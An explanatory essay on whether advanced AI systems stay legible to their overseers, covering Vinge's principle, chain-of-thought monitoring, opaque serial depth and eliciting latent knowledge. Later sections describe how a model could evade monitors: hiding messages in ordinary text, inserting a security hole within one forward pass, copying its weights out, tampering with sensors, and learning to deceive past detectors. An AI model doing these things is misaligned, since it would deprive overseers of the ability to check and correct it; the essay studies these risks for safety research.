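# Whether learned AI systems stay partly legible to their overseers as they surpass human ability

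## The objection and the claim it answers

In AI safety research, an AI system is legible to the extent that people can predict its strategy, follow its reasoning, explain its actions afterwards, or check its results. An overseer, the person, team or AI tool responsible for judging what the system is doing, needs to be able to do at least one of these. Researchers disagree about how legible a system remains once it becomes more capable than the people watching it. One argument holds that people can predict that a smarter mind will reach its goal, but not how. It goes back to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. The objection is that real AI systems have limited computation and learn largely from human data, so people can still partly follow them.

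### From fictional geniuses to Deep Blue

The argument started as a remark about writing fiction. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry on a website about making advanced AI pursue what people intend, reprints Vinge's account and adds Yudkowsky's rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who really knew how such a character would think would already be that smart.

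Authors have some ways around the rule. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Such a character thinks faster than the author but has no thoughts the author could not have had. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) draws a similar distinction for machines. A "weakly superhuman" machine would be a human-like mind running very fast. Strong superhumanity would take more than speed, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would hardly arrive at a human insight. The difference matters greatly to an overseer because people with a good record and enough time can retrace the steps of a mind that is merely faster than theirs.

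Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the rule to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known its moves in advance. They did know the criterion it used to choose moves, and that its choices would tend towards winning positions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of knowledge, in which the observer becomes less sure of a smarter agent's next action and more sure of its outcome.

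Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument into a short proof by contradiction. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof applies only to precise and consistent prediction. A person who foresees six decisions in ten does not contradict the definition, and Yampolskiy grants that forecasts better than chance remain possible.

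Vinge's Principle also assumes that the person predicts without machine aid. A reader of the Arbital entry pointed out that someone with enough patience could get every one of Deep Blue's moves right by working through its calculations by hand. An overseer with a copy of an AI system can do the same thing faster by running the copy. This reveals the system's move but not the reason for it, and it helps only as far as the trial resembles the real situation.

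### The same forecast for each move, a different one for the game

A chess player can be unsure which moves Deep Blue will make and still expect to lose to it, as a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *Expected creative surprises* (2008) illustrates. In Arbital's later version, the player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make next. Even a beginner can make a well-calibrated forecast by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance, though the forecast is useless. Now imagine a second machine, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the player's probabilities. In any given position, the player's forecast is therefore the same for both machines, yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

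Suppose, for simplicity, that a position offers two plausible moves, one winning and one losing. The player cannot tell which is which, and so gives each a 50 percent chance of being played. Deep Blue will almost certainly find the winning move, while RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin. The player's odds are the same for both opponents, but only Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good. Over 40 such positions in a row, RandomBlue's chance of choosing correctly every time is one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

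Surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue therefore have opposite implications for the player. Let EU[x] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move x. Predicting that Deep Blue will play x means predicting that EU[x] > EU[y] for every other legal move y. If it instead plays a move z that looked unlikely, its search rated z above everything the player had considered best, and the player should expect the rest of the game to go worse. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder chosen at random.

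All this depends on the player being unable to work out the consequences of the rules. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, illustrates this with the chess engine Stockfish 17. The rules of chess determine where every line of play leads, but no human can work through all the lines, so a stronger player's surprising move is evidence of a fact about chess that the weaker player didn't know. A reasoner who could compute everything would put nearly all the probability on Deep Blue's actual move, and a RandomBlue that drew its moves from that forecast would play about as well as Deep Blue.

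### How far the claim reaches

Chess is one case of what *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes more generally. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot say sharply what it can and cannot do. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but fully containable off it, because the novice knows that it will not knock over the pieces. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but Yudkowsky allows for others. Weak systems are not automatically legible, because a program that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the problem that they handle badly.

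The objection also has a strong form, in which the agent uses facts that people do not have. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century householder who looks at a sketch of an air conditioner and cannot see that it would cool the house. The example assumes that nobody explains how the machine works or switches it on. Once somebody switches it on, the householder can feel the cold air.

The claim fails in domains that are simple and closed. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* contrasts such games with "rich" domains, where more computing power keeps finding better solutions. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* gives a test: if people are still discovering better strategies in a domain, the domain is rich. Chess and geopolitics are rich by this test, as is most of what anyone would want a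 powerful AI for. Yudkowsky adds that even the exception for simple games is fragile, because every game takes place inside the real world, so a tic-tac-toe program that found a way onto the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

### Goals, means and four senses of legibility

The original claim already allows that people can know a smarter agent's goals and the outcomes it will reach, and even something general about its methods. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict each turn but has no doubt about where the ride will end. Arbital adds that people who came across a well-designed alien machine could guess what its metal pipes and superconducting cables were for without knowing what the aliens ultimately wanted. To disagree with the original claim, an objector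 has to maintain that people also keep a useful amount of knowledge about means, that is, about the particular way a given system pursues its goal.

The ride to the airport also shows how the four senses of legibility differ. Predicting is knowing the route, or its general direction, before the car sets off. Following is understanding each turn as the friend gives the reason for it. Explaining is working out afterwards, from a map and the day's traffic reports, why the car left the main road. Checking is looking at the terminal building and the clock to see whether the car reached the airport on time.

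Predicting, following, explaining and checking can each occur without the others. Yudkowsky's visitor can check the result but cannot predict the route. Someone who has made the trip with this friend ten times may predict every turn without knowing why the friend always avoids the bridge. A talkative driver lets the passenger follow a route that the passenger would never have foreseen. If the driver leaves out the real reason for a detour, though, the passenger can follow the account and still not have an explanation. With a silent driver there is nothing to follow, but the evening news about an accident may explain the route afterwards. Checking can also be easy in one respect and hard in another. A taxi passenger sees at once that the car has reached the airport, but not whether the driver took the long way round to raise the fare.

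*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of prediction, gives a general reason for this. Any understanding of a complicated system leaves out some detail, and a description that works for predicting the system's average behaviour may be the wrong one for controlling it or explaining how it fails. Evidence that an AI system is legible in one sense is therefore weak evidence that it is legible in others.

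### How language models learn and work

Deep Blue ran on rules that its programmers had largely written. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, and nobody writes their rules. Such a model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers. The model then uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers passing through the layers are the model's internal activity, and the many adjustable values that govern the transformations are its weights.

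The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across huge amounts of mostly human-written text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the correct tokens. The score is normally the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same website as the Stockfish example, explains that this rule is used because a model scores best under it by giving 80 percent probability to things that happen 80 percent of the time. A cruder rule would push the model to put all the probability on the most likely answer. The text contains the products of many human tasks, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a model has to learn to perform those tasks to predict the text well.

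Next comes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. The model attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score, such as writing a program that passed its tests. The reward does not have to favour human methods. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was trained in a similar sequence. According to the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, it learned first from the moves in human games and then by playing against earlier versions of itself.

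Many models write a chain of thought, which is text they produce for themselves before they answer or act. An overseer can read this text, or use interpretability methods, which explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity and weights without relying on what the model writes.

### What the objection claims

The objection has four grounds. First, a system with limited computation cannot work out the best action in every situation, so it must reuse heuristics, which are rules that take little computation and work in many cases but fail in some. People can learn to recognise these heuristics. Second, a model trained on human text learns human strategies along with human vocabulary. Third, when a model reasons in writing, an overseer can read what it writes. Fourth, where the written reasoning is missing or misleading, overseers can use interpretability tools to look for the reasoning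 inside the network.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes one version of the case. It claims that experts can make sense of most moves by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without any human games. To meet the post's standard, an expert only has to give the pros and cons that make a move a leading candidate, not say why AlphaZero preferred it to the next best move. Explaining moves this way after the fact would not let anyone play like AlphaZero. A commenter replied that one should extrapolate from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, in order of richness, which gives a less comforting picture.

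The claim depends heavily on describing these systems as bounded, learned and only partly legible. "Bounded" means that their computation is limited, but so was Deep Blue's, and its programmers still could not foresee its moves. A bound helps the overseer only if it forces a system into habits that people can recognise or, according to one argument, into writing down any long chain of steps. A bounded system can at least still make mistakes that people recognise. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a position in which a top chess engine made an error familiar to human players by recommending a line because it won material, although the extra material led only to a draw.

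Learning is the reason to expect human strategies in a language model, at least while its concepts stay human, a point on which Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree. But learning also makes a system's goals harder to know. Deep Blue's programmers knew the program's criterion because they had written it, whereas *Keep the Future Human* warns that an AI system may form goals only very indirectly related to its training objective. The original argument takes knowledge of a system's goals for granted, and with a learned system that knowledge needs evidence.

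As for "partly", *Vingean agency*, another LessWrong post, describes a spectrum. At one end is an agent so simple that an observer can predict it completely, and at the other is an agent that knows everything the observer knows and more. In between are agents that know some things the observer doesn't, but not everything the observer knows. The discussion under the post uses the example of a car mechanic. The customer expects the mechanic to open the bonnet and pick up a wrench, but can't say which action a particular fault calls for. Whether such limited knowledge is enough depends on what the overseer needs it for. The customer knows too little to repair the car but enough to notice if the mechanic starts unscrewing the radio.

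## Limited computation as a reason to expect readable reasoning

Two arguments link limited computation to legibility. The first, the case for reusable heuristics, comes from psychology and applies to any mind with limited computation. The second applies only to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down, and an overseer can follow its reasoning by reading what it writes.

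### Bounded rationality and the chess master's memory

Classical economic models assume a decision-maker who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can calculate which option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s proposed a decision-maker limited to the "computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". The entry also describes a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised. A perfectly rational person who bets on a remote digit of pi has to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

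Simon thought that real agents use rules of thumb and settle for an option that is good enough. A short profile of Simon, also called *Bounded Rationality*, describes a shopper who finds an acceptable jam and buys it every month instead of comparing everything on the shelves. Someone who watched this shopper for a few months could predict the next jar. Similarly, a machine that meets far more situations than it can work through from scratch has to treat many of them alike, so its behaviour will repeat in ways an observer can learn.

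Chess offers some of the best evidence that skill depends on reuse. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but no more of them. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions from real games to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the board from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master put roughly 16 in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see a position as a handful of familiar groups, or chunks, of four or five pieces each. Recognising a chunk brings good moves to mind without a long search.

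### Reuse without a short list of rules

In *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) defended an estimate that a master knows about 50,000 of these chunks, which is comparable to the vocabulary of a college-educated person. The psychologist Dennis Holding had argued for a smaller number because one chunk could cover the same arrangement of pieces anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by flipping positions from left to right, which keeps every attack and defence but moves the pieces to unfamiliar squares. A computer model that had learned its chunks from grandmaster games recalled 65 percent of the pieces in ordinary positions and 53 percent in flipped ones, and human players also remembered flipped positions less well. Most chunks therefore seem to be patterns of pieces on particular squares.

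A mind with limited computation has a reason to store many specific patterns. A general rule uses less memory, but it takes time to apply because the mind has to fit it to the case at hand, whereas a specific pattern works at once. Large language models have billions of weights in which to store rules but only a fixed number of layers in which to apply them, so one would expect them to favour many narrow rules.

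An observer may be able to learn a long list of patterns, since people learn vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. But masters spend years learning the patterns of a single board game, and they cannot simply dictate them to someone else. Chase and Simon observed that practice turns slow, conscious reasoning into fast, unconscious perception, which players probably cannot describe accurately. In this respect, becoming efficient makes players less legible than they were as beginners, when they could at least report the moves they worked through one at a time.

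Saving computation does not favour rules that people would recognise, either. Which rules take little computation depends on the machine. A neural network can easily compare thousands of numbers at once, but a rule that does this may have no short description in words. Limited computation is a good reason to expect reuse, but gives little reason to expect a few familiar rules, so researchers have to examine the inside of a trained network to find out which heuristics it has. The argument also weakens as systems improve, since more memory and training leave room for more rules.

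### Why a transformer has to write

The argument about transformers is tighter because it rests on how information moves through the network. A transformer produces each token in one trip through all its layers, called a forward pass. Each layer can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel, but this doesn't help when one step needs the result of the step before. A layer can also use what lower layers calculated for earlier tokens, so information moves forward along the text as well as up through the layers, but it never moves back down. The only way to return a result from the top of the network to the bottom is to write it as a token, which the next pass reads.

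The limit on how many sequential steps a model can complete in one pass sets a minimum on how much it must write. Suppose a task takes S steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model can complete D such steps in one pass, where D is its serial depth. The model then needs at least S/D passes, rounded up. It must write down intermediate results after every pass except the last, which produces the answer. With S = 1,000 and D = 100, the model needs ten passes and must write intermediate results nine times. Doubling D to 200 reduces this to five passes and four sets of written results. At D = 1,000, the model can answer in one pass, without writing any intermediate text for an overseer to read.

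In principle, nine hand-overs could take only nine tokens, about the length of a short sentence. Models that reason in writing often produce thousands of tokens, so either hard tasks need much more text than this calculation implies, or models could do without much of what they write.

### What writing adds, in theory and in experiments

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the problems a slightly idealised transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it may write before answering. If it writes none, it can solve only problems in TC0, roughly those solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose size does not grow too quickly with the input. On standard conjectures, that rules out deciding whether a route exists between two points on a large map of one-way streets. Letting the number of tokens grow with the logarithm of the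 input length adds little. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can imitate any machine with a fixed set of states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, and its construction shows how writing lifts the limit. Any computation of this sort can take the form of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. In the construction, the model uses each pass to look up the two values that the next gate needs, calculate the result and write it as one token. Later passes take in the written values at the bottom layer, so a model with few layers can work through a circuit of any depth. T tokens are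 enough for a circuit with T gates.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on such problems. In one, the model had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing, even when the training data included the correct intermediate result at every point in the input. Models that wrote out the intermediate results learned the task with few layers. The improvement therefore depended on the models feeding their own results back in, not only on the extra information in the training data.

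Both sets of theorems describe what some transformer with suitable weights could do, but an overseer cares about the particular model in use. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for every transformer, however its developers trained it. If a finished chain of thought is replaced with something that does not depend on its content, such as filler, the model's accuracy falls to the task's "ceiling" or below it. The ceiling is the best score that any circuit of fixed depth can achieve on the task.

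For their main test, the researchers chose a problem that a model can do very little of without writing out its steps. The model is given a series of rotations of an object and must identify the final orientation from 60 possibilities. Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate orientation were right every time, for series of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from random guessing.

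Published reasoning models also depended on their text. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four models by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model solved the most problems without its chain, about a third of them, but the share it could solve only with the chain was similar to that of the smaller models. This is mildly encouraging for overseers, since greater ability did not reduce the dependence on text. But the models had only 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on MATH-500 without a chain. The drop in accuracy shows how much these models depend on the chain, and a better model might depend on it less.

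### Tasks with fewer steps than they seem to have

The calculation with S and D works only if S counts steps that no method can shorten. Adding up 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 additions, but someone with enough helpers could add the numbers in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Transformers are good at this kind of shortcut. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that 32 layers are enough to keep track of a changing state over an input of 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000.

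Experiments show the same pattern on a small scale. When He and colleagues trained models to solve the rotation problem without writing, a model with two layers could keep track of about eight rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the reach, whereas doubling D in the worked example only doubled it. An overseer also cannot infer S from how people solve a problem, because a more capable system may find a shorter method and no longer need the text that the longer one required.

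However, some evidence suggests that models need more text than the minimum. Li and colleagues proved that a very short chain of thought adds almost nothing on long inputs, because a wide enough network could try every possible short chain in parallel. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each part of the network attends to a single earlier position. According to the survey of such results in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the paper shows that this transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to the input length to multiply two numbers, or even to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Researchers have proved few results of this kind, according to the same survey.

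Models may also struggle to learn to write out fewer steps. He and colleagues trained some models to write down only every second, fourth or later orientation in the rotation problem. None did better than chance, although a four-layer model trained to answer without a written chain could follow about 30 rotations in one pass. A network may therefore fail to learn to skip steps even when it is deep enough to do so. This gives overseers some margin, but the margin depends on training methods that developers are trying to improve.

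### Measuring how deep a model is

Counting layers is a crude way to measure serial depth because designers do not agree on what a layer is. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the last, that does not pass through anything people can read. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper limits ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they cannot replace D in the worked example because they count additions and multiplications, and a single step of reasoning may take many of those.

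Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, an internal width of d numbers per token and a text of n tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

A model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192 that processes a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the width raises this to 9,000, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 17,200. Developers can therefore widen a transformer to make it much bigger without making it much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, and none of those that reason in text exceeds 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of some long but very small calculations, and the researchers regard this as a flaw in their definition of depth.

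A change of design can increase depth much faster than ordinary growth does. Some experimental models reason by passing their internal activity straight back to the bottom layer, without converting it into a token. The depths of successive passes add up, so the 100-layer model above would reach a depth of 8.6 million after 1,000 such passes. Recurrent depth, which sends activity through the same layers more than once before each token, has a milder effect. Running the layers twice doubles the depth, which Sheffield and colleagues equate with years of ordinary growth. Some reporting suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have this design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a model that stores its internal activity in a permanent memory and reads it back later. In such a model, the number of layers doesn't limit how much unseen reasoning can build up.

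Some unusual designs are less of a problem for overseers. Text-diffusion models produce a whole passage at once and revise it over several passes. If people can read the intermediate drafts, the opaque depth is only that of one pass. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one such model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but that this may not hold for later models with other designs or more reinforcement learning.

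All these figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human material and the developer has not since turned it into a code for something else. They chose this rule so that a developer could calculate a model's depth before training it, but under it a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. A low score means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, whether or not anyone can understand them.

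### Needing to write and tending to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, distinguishes two reasons why a model's text might reveal its reasoning. A model has to reason in writing to finish a hard enough task, but on an easier task it may only tend to do so. For example, a model that writes three lines of working before giving the sum of two small numbers probably did not need them.

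The difference matters because a tendency to write out reasoning is easier to lose than a need to do so. A developer who penalises long answers may train the tendency away, and a model that learns that someone is reading its text may suppress it. The need lasts as long as the model can't complete the task in one pass. By reading chains of thought, overseers have already caught models misbehaving, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much those successes depended on need rather than tendency.

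A model that has to write out its reasoning may still write it in a form people can't read. Korbak and colleagues claim that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought". The network's design supports only the first claim. The second depends on pretraining, in which models learn to use words much as people do, and they warn that heavy reinforcement learning may weaken this habit. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the chain of thought is a string of gate values, and a reader without a plan of the circuit would see only zeros and ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer can in theory hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no reader could detect them.

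The need to write out reasoning also doesn't make the text complete or truthful. Suppose a model has to repair a long program and also intends to leave a security hole in it. The repair may require pages of written reasoning, but the decision to leave out one check may fit into a single forward pass without being written down. The pages can then be accurate about everything else. Korbak and colleagues accept that the visible reasoning may look harmless even on a hard task, while the incriminating part stays hidden.

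Some harmful acts take only a few steps, but Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious ones require long reasoning, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. They leave open whether this holds for the worst harms in general, and they expect short dangerous acts to become more common as people trust AI systems with more important work. For example, a model that already has permission to delete a company's records could do so without an elaborate plan.

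## Arguments about whether AI concepts stay human beyond human ability

Overseers can follow a model's written reasoning, or a map of its internal activity, only if they understand the concepts in it. A language model learns many of its concepts from human text, but it may not keep them once it surpasses human ability. The main arguments about this date from 2019 to 2022, when AI surpassed people in only a few narrow fields, so these arguments rely more on reasoning than on observation.

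### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, forecast how legibility changes as models improve. Hubinger (2019) reports the forecast in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but cautions that the post is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. In this forecast, the weakest models are easy to understand internally. Models become harder to understand as they grow more powerful, then easier until about human level, and then harder again.

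Interpretability starts high because simple models contain little to understand. A linear regression might predict a house's price by multiplying each fact about the house by a fixed number and adding up the results, so anyone can read off what an extra bedroom is worth. Olah thinks somewhat larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity for the concepts their task needs, and so use confused ones that only roughly match them. A small image network might have a single detector that responds to both fur and carpet. A bigger network has room to separate the two, and its concepts become clearer to people. Olah had seen this in practice with the image-recognition network InceptionV1, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. Olah expects interpretability to stop improving near human level, as models move on to concepts that are "still crisp but now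 quite alien".

The two falls in legibility therefore have different causes. A middling model's concepts are muddled, so even a perfect tool would not find clear ones. A superhuman model has precise concepts that people lack. People may or may not be able to learn them, as medical students learn to see tumours in scans that untrained people can't make out.

Observations support only the rising part of the graph, and they come from image networks. The graph also treats ability as a single quantity, although a system can be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another. For example, it might be past the peak in chess but not yet have reached it in law. Olah nevertheless thinks that, with enough effort, researchers could translate a whole network into a faithful program that people can read, though it might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system.

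Hubinger doubts that interpretability falls at the end of the graph. On this view, the fall appears only because the graph assumes an unaided human overseer. An overseer with AI assistance might find that interpretability keeps rising or levels off at a high point. This is plausible, but the overseer would have to rely on the assistant's account of an unfamiliar concept, and someone would have to establish that the account is accurate.

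### Yudkowsky's case for alien minds

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. One is that an AI system's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Nobody knew what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was thinking, and Yudkowsky believes that even someone who could see past its billions of numbers would probably find little that translates into human thought.

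Yudkowsky argues that a network trained on human text, as GPT-3 was, need not think like a human. Text shows only the surface of human thinking, and no dataset contains the machinery underneath, so a network that learns to predict the text has to develop machinery of its own. If the network becomes powerful, he argues, it will be because it contains something that can figure people out. That something could do so without thinking like them, just as a biologist can predict where a bee's dance will send the hive without thinking like a bee.

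Yudkowsky expects little help from interpretability. He argues that developers can't tell from a chart of which words a layer attends to whether the system is planning to kill them. Even if they found such a plan in a moderately capable system, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger system without one. Using the tools in training brings a further danger. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception inside it, training rewards the model both for deceiving less and for deceiving in ways the detector misses. This danger is common ground, since Hubinger quotes a similar warning from a paper that Olah co-wrote.

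Plans are the other problem. Under Vinge's Principle, people can't predict a smarter agent's plan. *AGI Ruin* adds that they can't evaluate it even when they have it in front of them. A plan that achieves something people could not achieve must use at least one fact they lacked, which is that these steps lead to that result. It also works through the real world, which nobody understands completely. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI system's plan in advance, the system is much weaker than they are in that field. But partial understanding can be enough to judge whether to use something. Hospitals, for example, use drugs whose effects nobody fully understands, because trials have provided enough evidence to justify using them.

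### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answers many of these points, mostly by stating a position without arguing for it. Christiano accepts that AI will eventually be "wildly superhuman" and that it has a good chance of deliberately taking power from people. Christiano's main objection is that Yudkowsky is much too confident.

Christiano agrees that interpretability is hard and that many people expect too much of it. But Yudkowsky's position seems to him to come from general intuitions, without much knowledge of the field. Showing that one way of using interpretability in training would fail doesn't show that every way would, because future researchers can choose the details. This is a good reason to be less certain of failure, though it gives no reason to expect success.

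On plans, Christiano answers that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, for example, but recovering them from their product can be hopeless. However, Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different kinds of checking. The multiplication leaves no room for a trick, while Yudkowsky has in mind a plan that might cause harm only later, from a system that may be trying to fool the person checking it. Christiano also rejects Yudkowsky's assumption that safety will depend on a single decisive act. If AI systems instead make many modest contributions to safety research, overseers can test each one separately, and a mistake about any one of them matters less.

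Christiano finds it "fairly plausible" that too much human thinking is hidden for a powerful system to learn by imitation alone. But progress in language models had raised Christiano's estimate to roughly even odds that systems trained to imitate human thought would be commercially competitive when AI began to transform the world. Developers could also combine imitation with rewards for results, and they have since done so by following pretraining with heavy reinforcement learning, so neither author's expectation has had a clean test.

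Christiano thinks it is an open question how alien AI minds will be. Even if language reflects thought only shallowly, a system may learn much of how to think by predicting people's words, because each prediction is corrected immediately, while a plan carried out in the world may take years to succeed or fail. Even a system with a very different mind might build its scientific knowledge by proposing and testing hypotheses in ways that scientists would recognise. And because AI is fast and cheap, it may transform the world well before it understands much that people don't. Christiano first wrote that such systems would also make human safety research obsolete by then, but withdrew this claim after a commenter questioned it.

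The remaining claim is mainly about timing. For a while, the most important AI systems may resemble Vinge's weakly superhuman machine, which thinks faster than people but in a similar way. Christiano doesn't expect this to last indefinitely. According to a note to the same post, an AI might tamper with sensors using facts so unfamiliar that people would miss the tampering even after studying the plan for a very long time.

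### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's own research gives overseers a reason to worry even about a model with familiar concepts, because the model may use a fact to make predictions without anyone being able to get that fact out of it. Christiano calls information inaccessible if people can't check it and a model doesn't start reporting it as a by-product of learning to report what they can check. For example, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. The model may do well because it represents what Alice is thinking, but if it describes her thoughts, the developers have nothing to compare the description with.

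*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond, using many sensors and security devices. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many such series and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would like best. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow. Footage of the diamond on its pedestal doesn't show that a plan is harmless, because a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or hacks the camera, can produce the same footage.

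To predict the output of a hacked camera, the predictor has to represent the hacking somewhere, and developers could try to extract that information. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

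Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Both are right in the easy cases, but if a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone while the simulator reports that it is safe.

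Correct training data can't separate a translator from a simulator, and mistakes in the data favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 of them wrong. A perfect translator disagrees with those 100 labels, while a perfect simulator copies the mistakes, so training rewards the simulator more.

Harder training cases only partly solve the problem. One person could tamper with the vault in a way that fools other people, and then supply the true answers. But a reporter could still pass by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick that people know. AI assistants could extend the list of known tricks by teaching people new science, but training a network may take less compute to find useful patterns than any process that also explains them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins,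 and suggest that a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train. In their worst case, the best model of the world has no parts that correspond to "diamond" or "robber", so a translator has no obvious place to start.

Alien concepts would therefore make the problem worse in two ways. People couldn't read the system's knowledge directly. The translator would also have to be long and complicated, while the simulator would need only a model of people, which a capable system probably already has.

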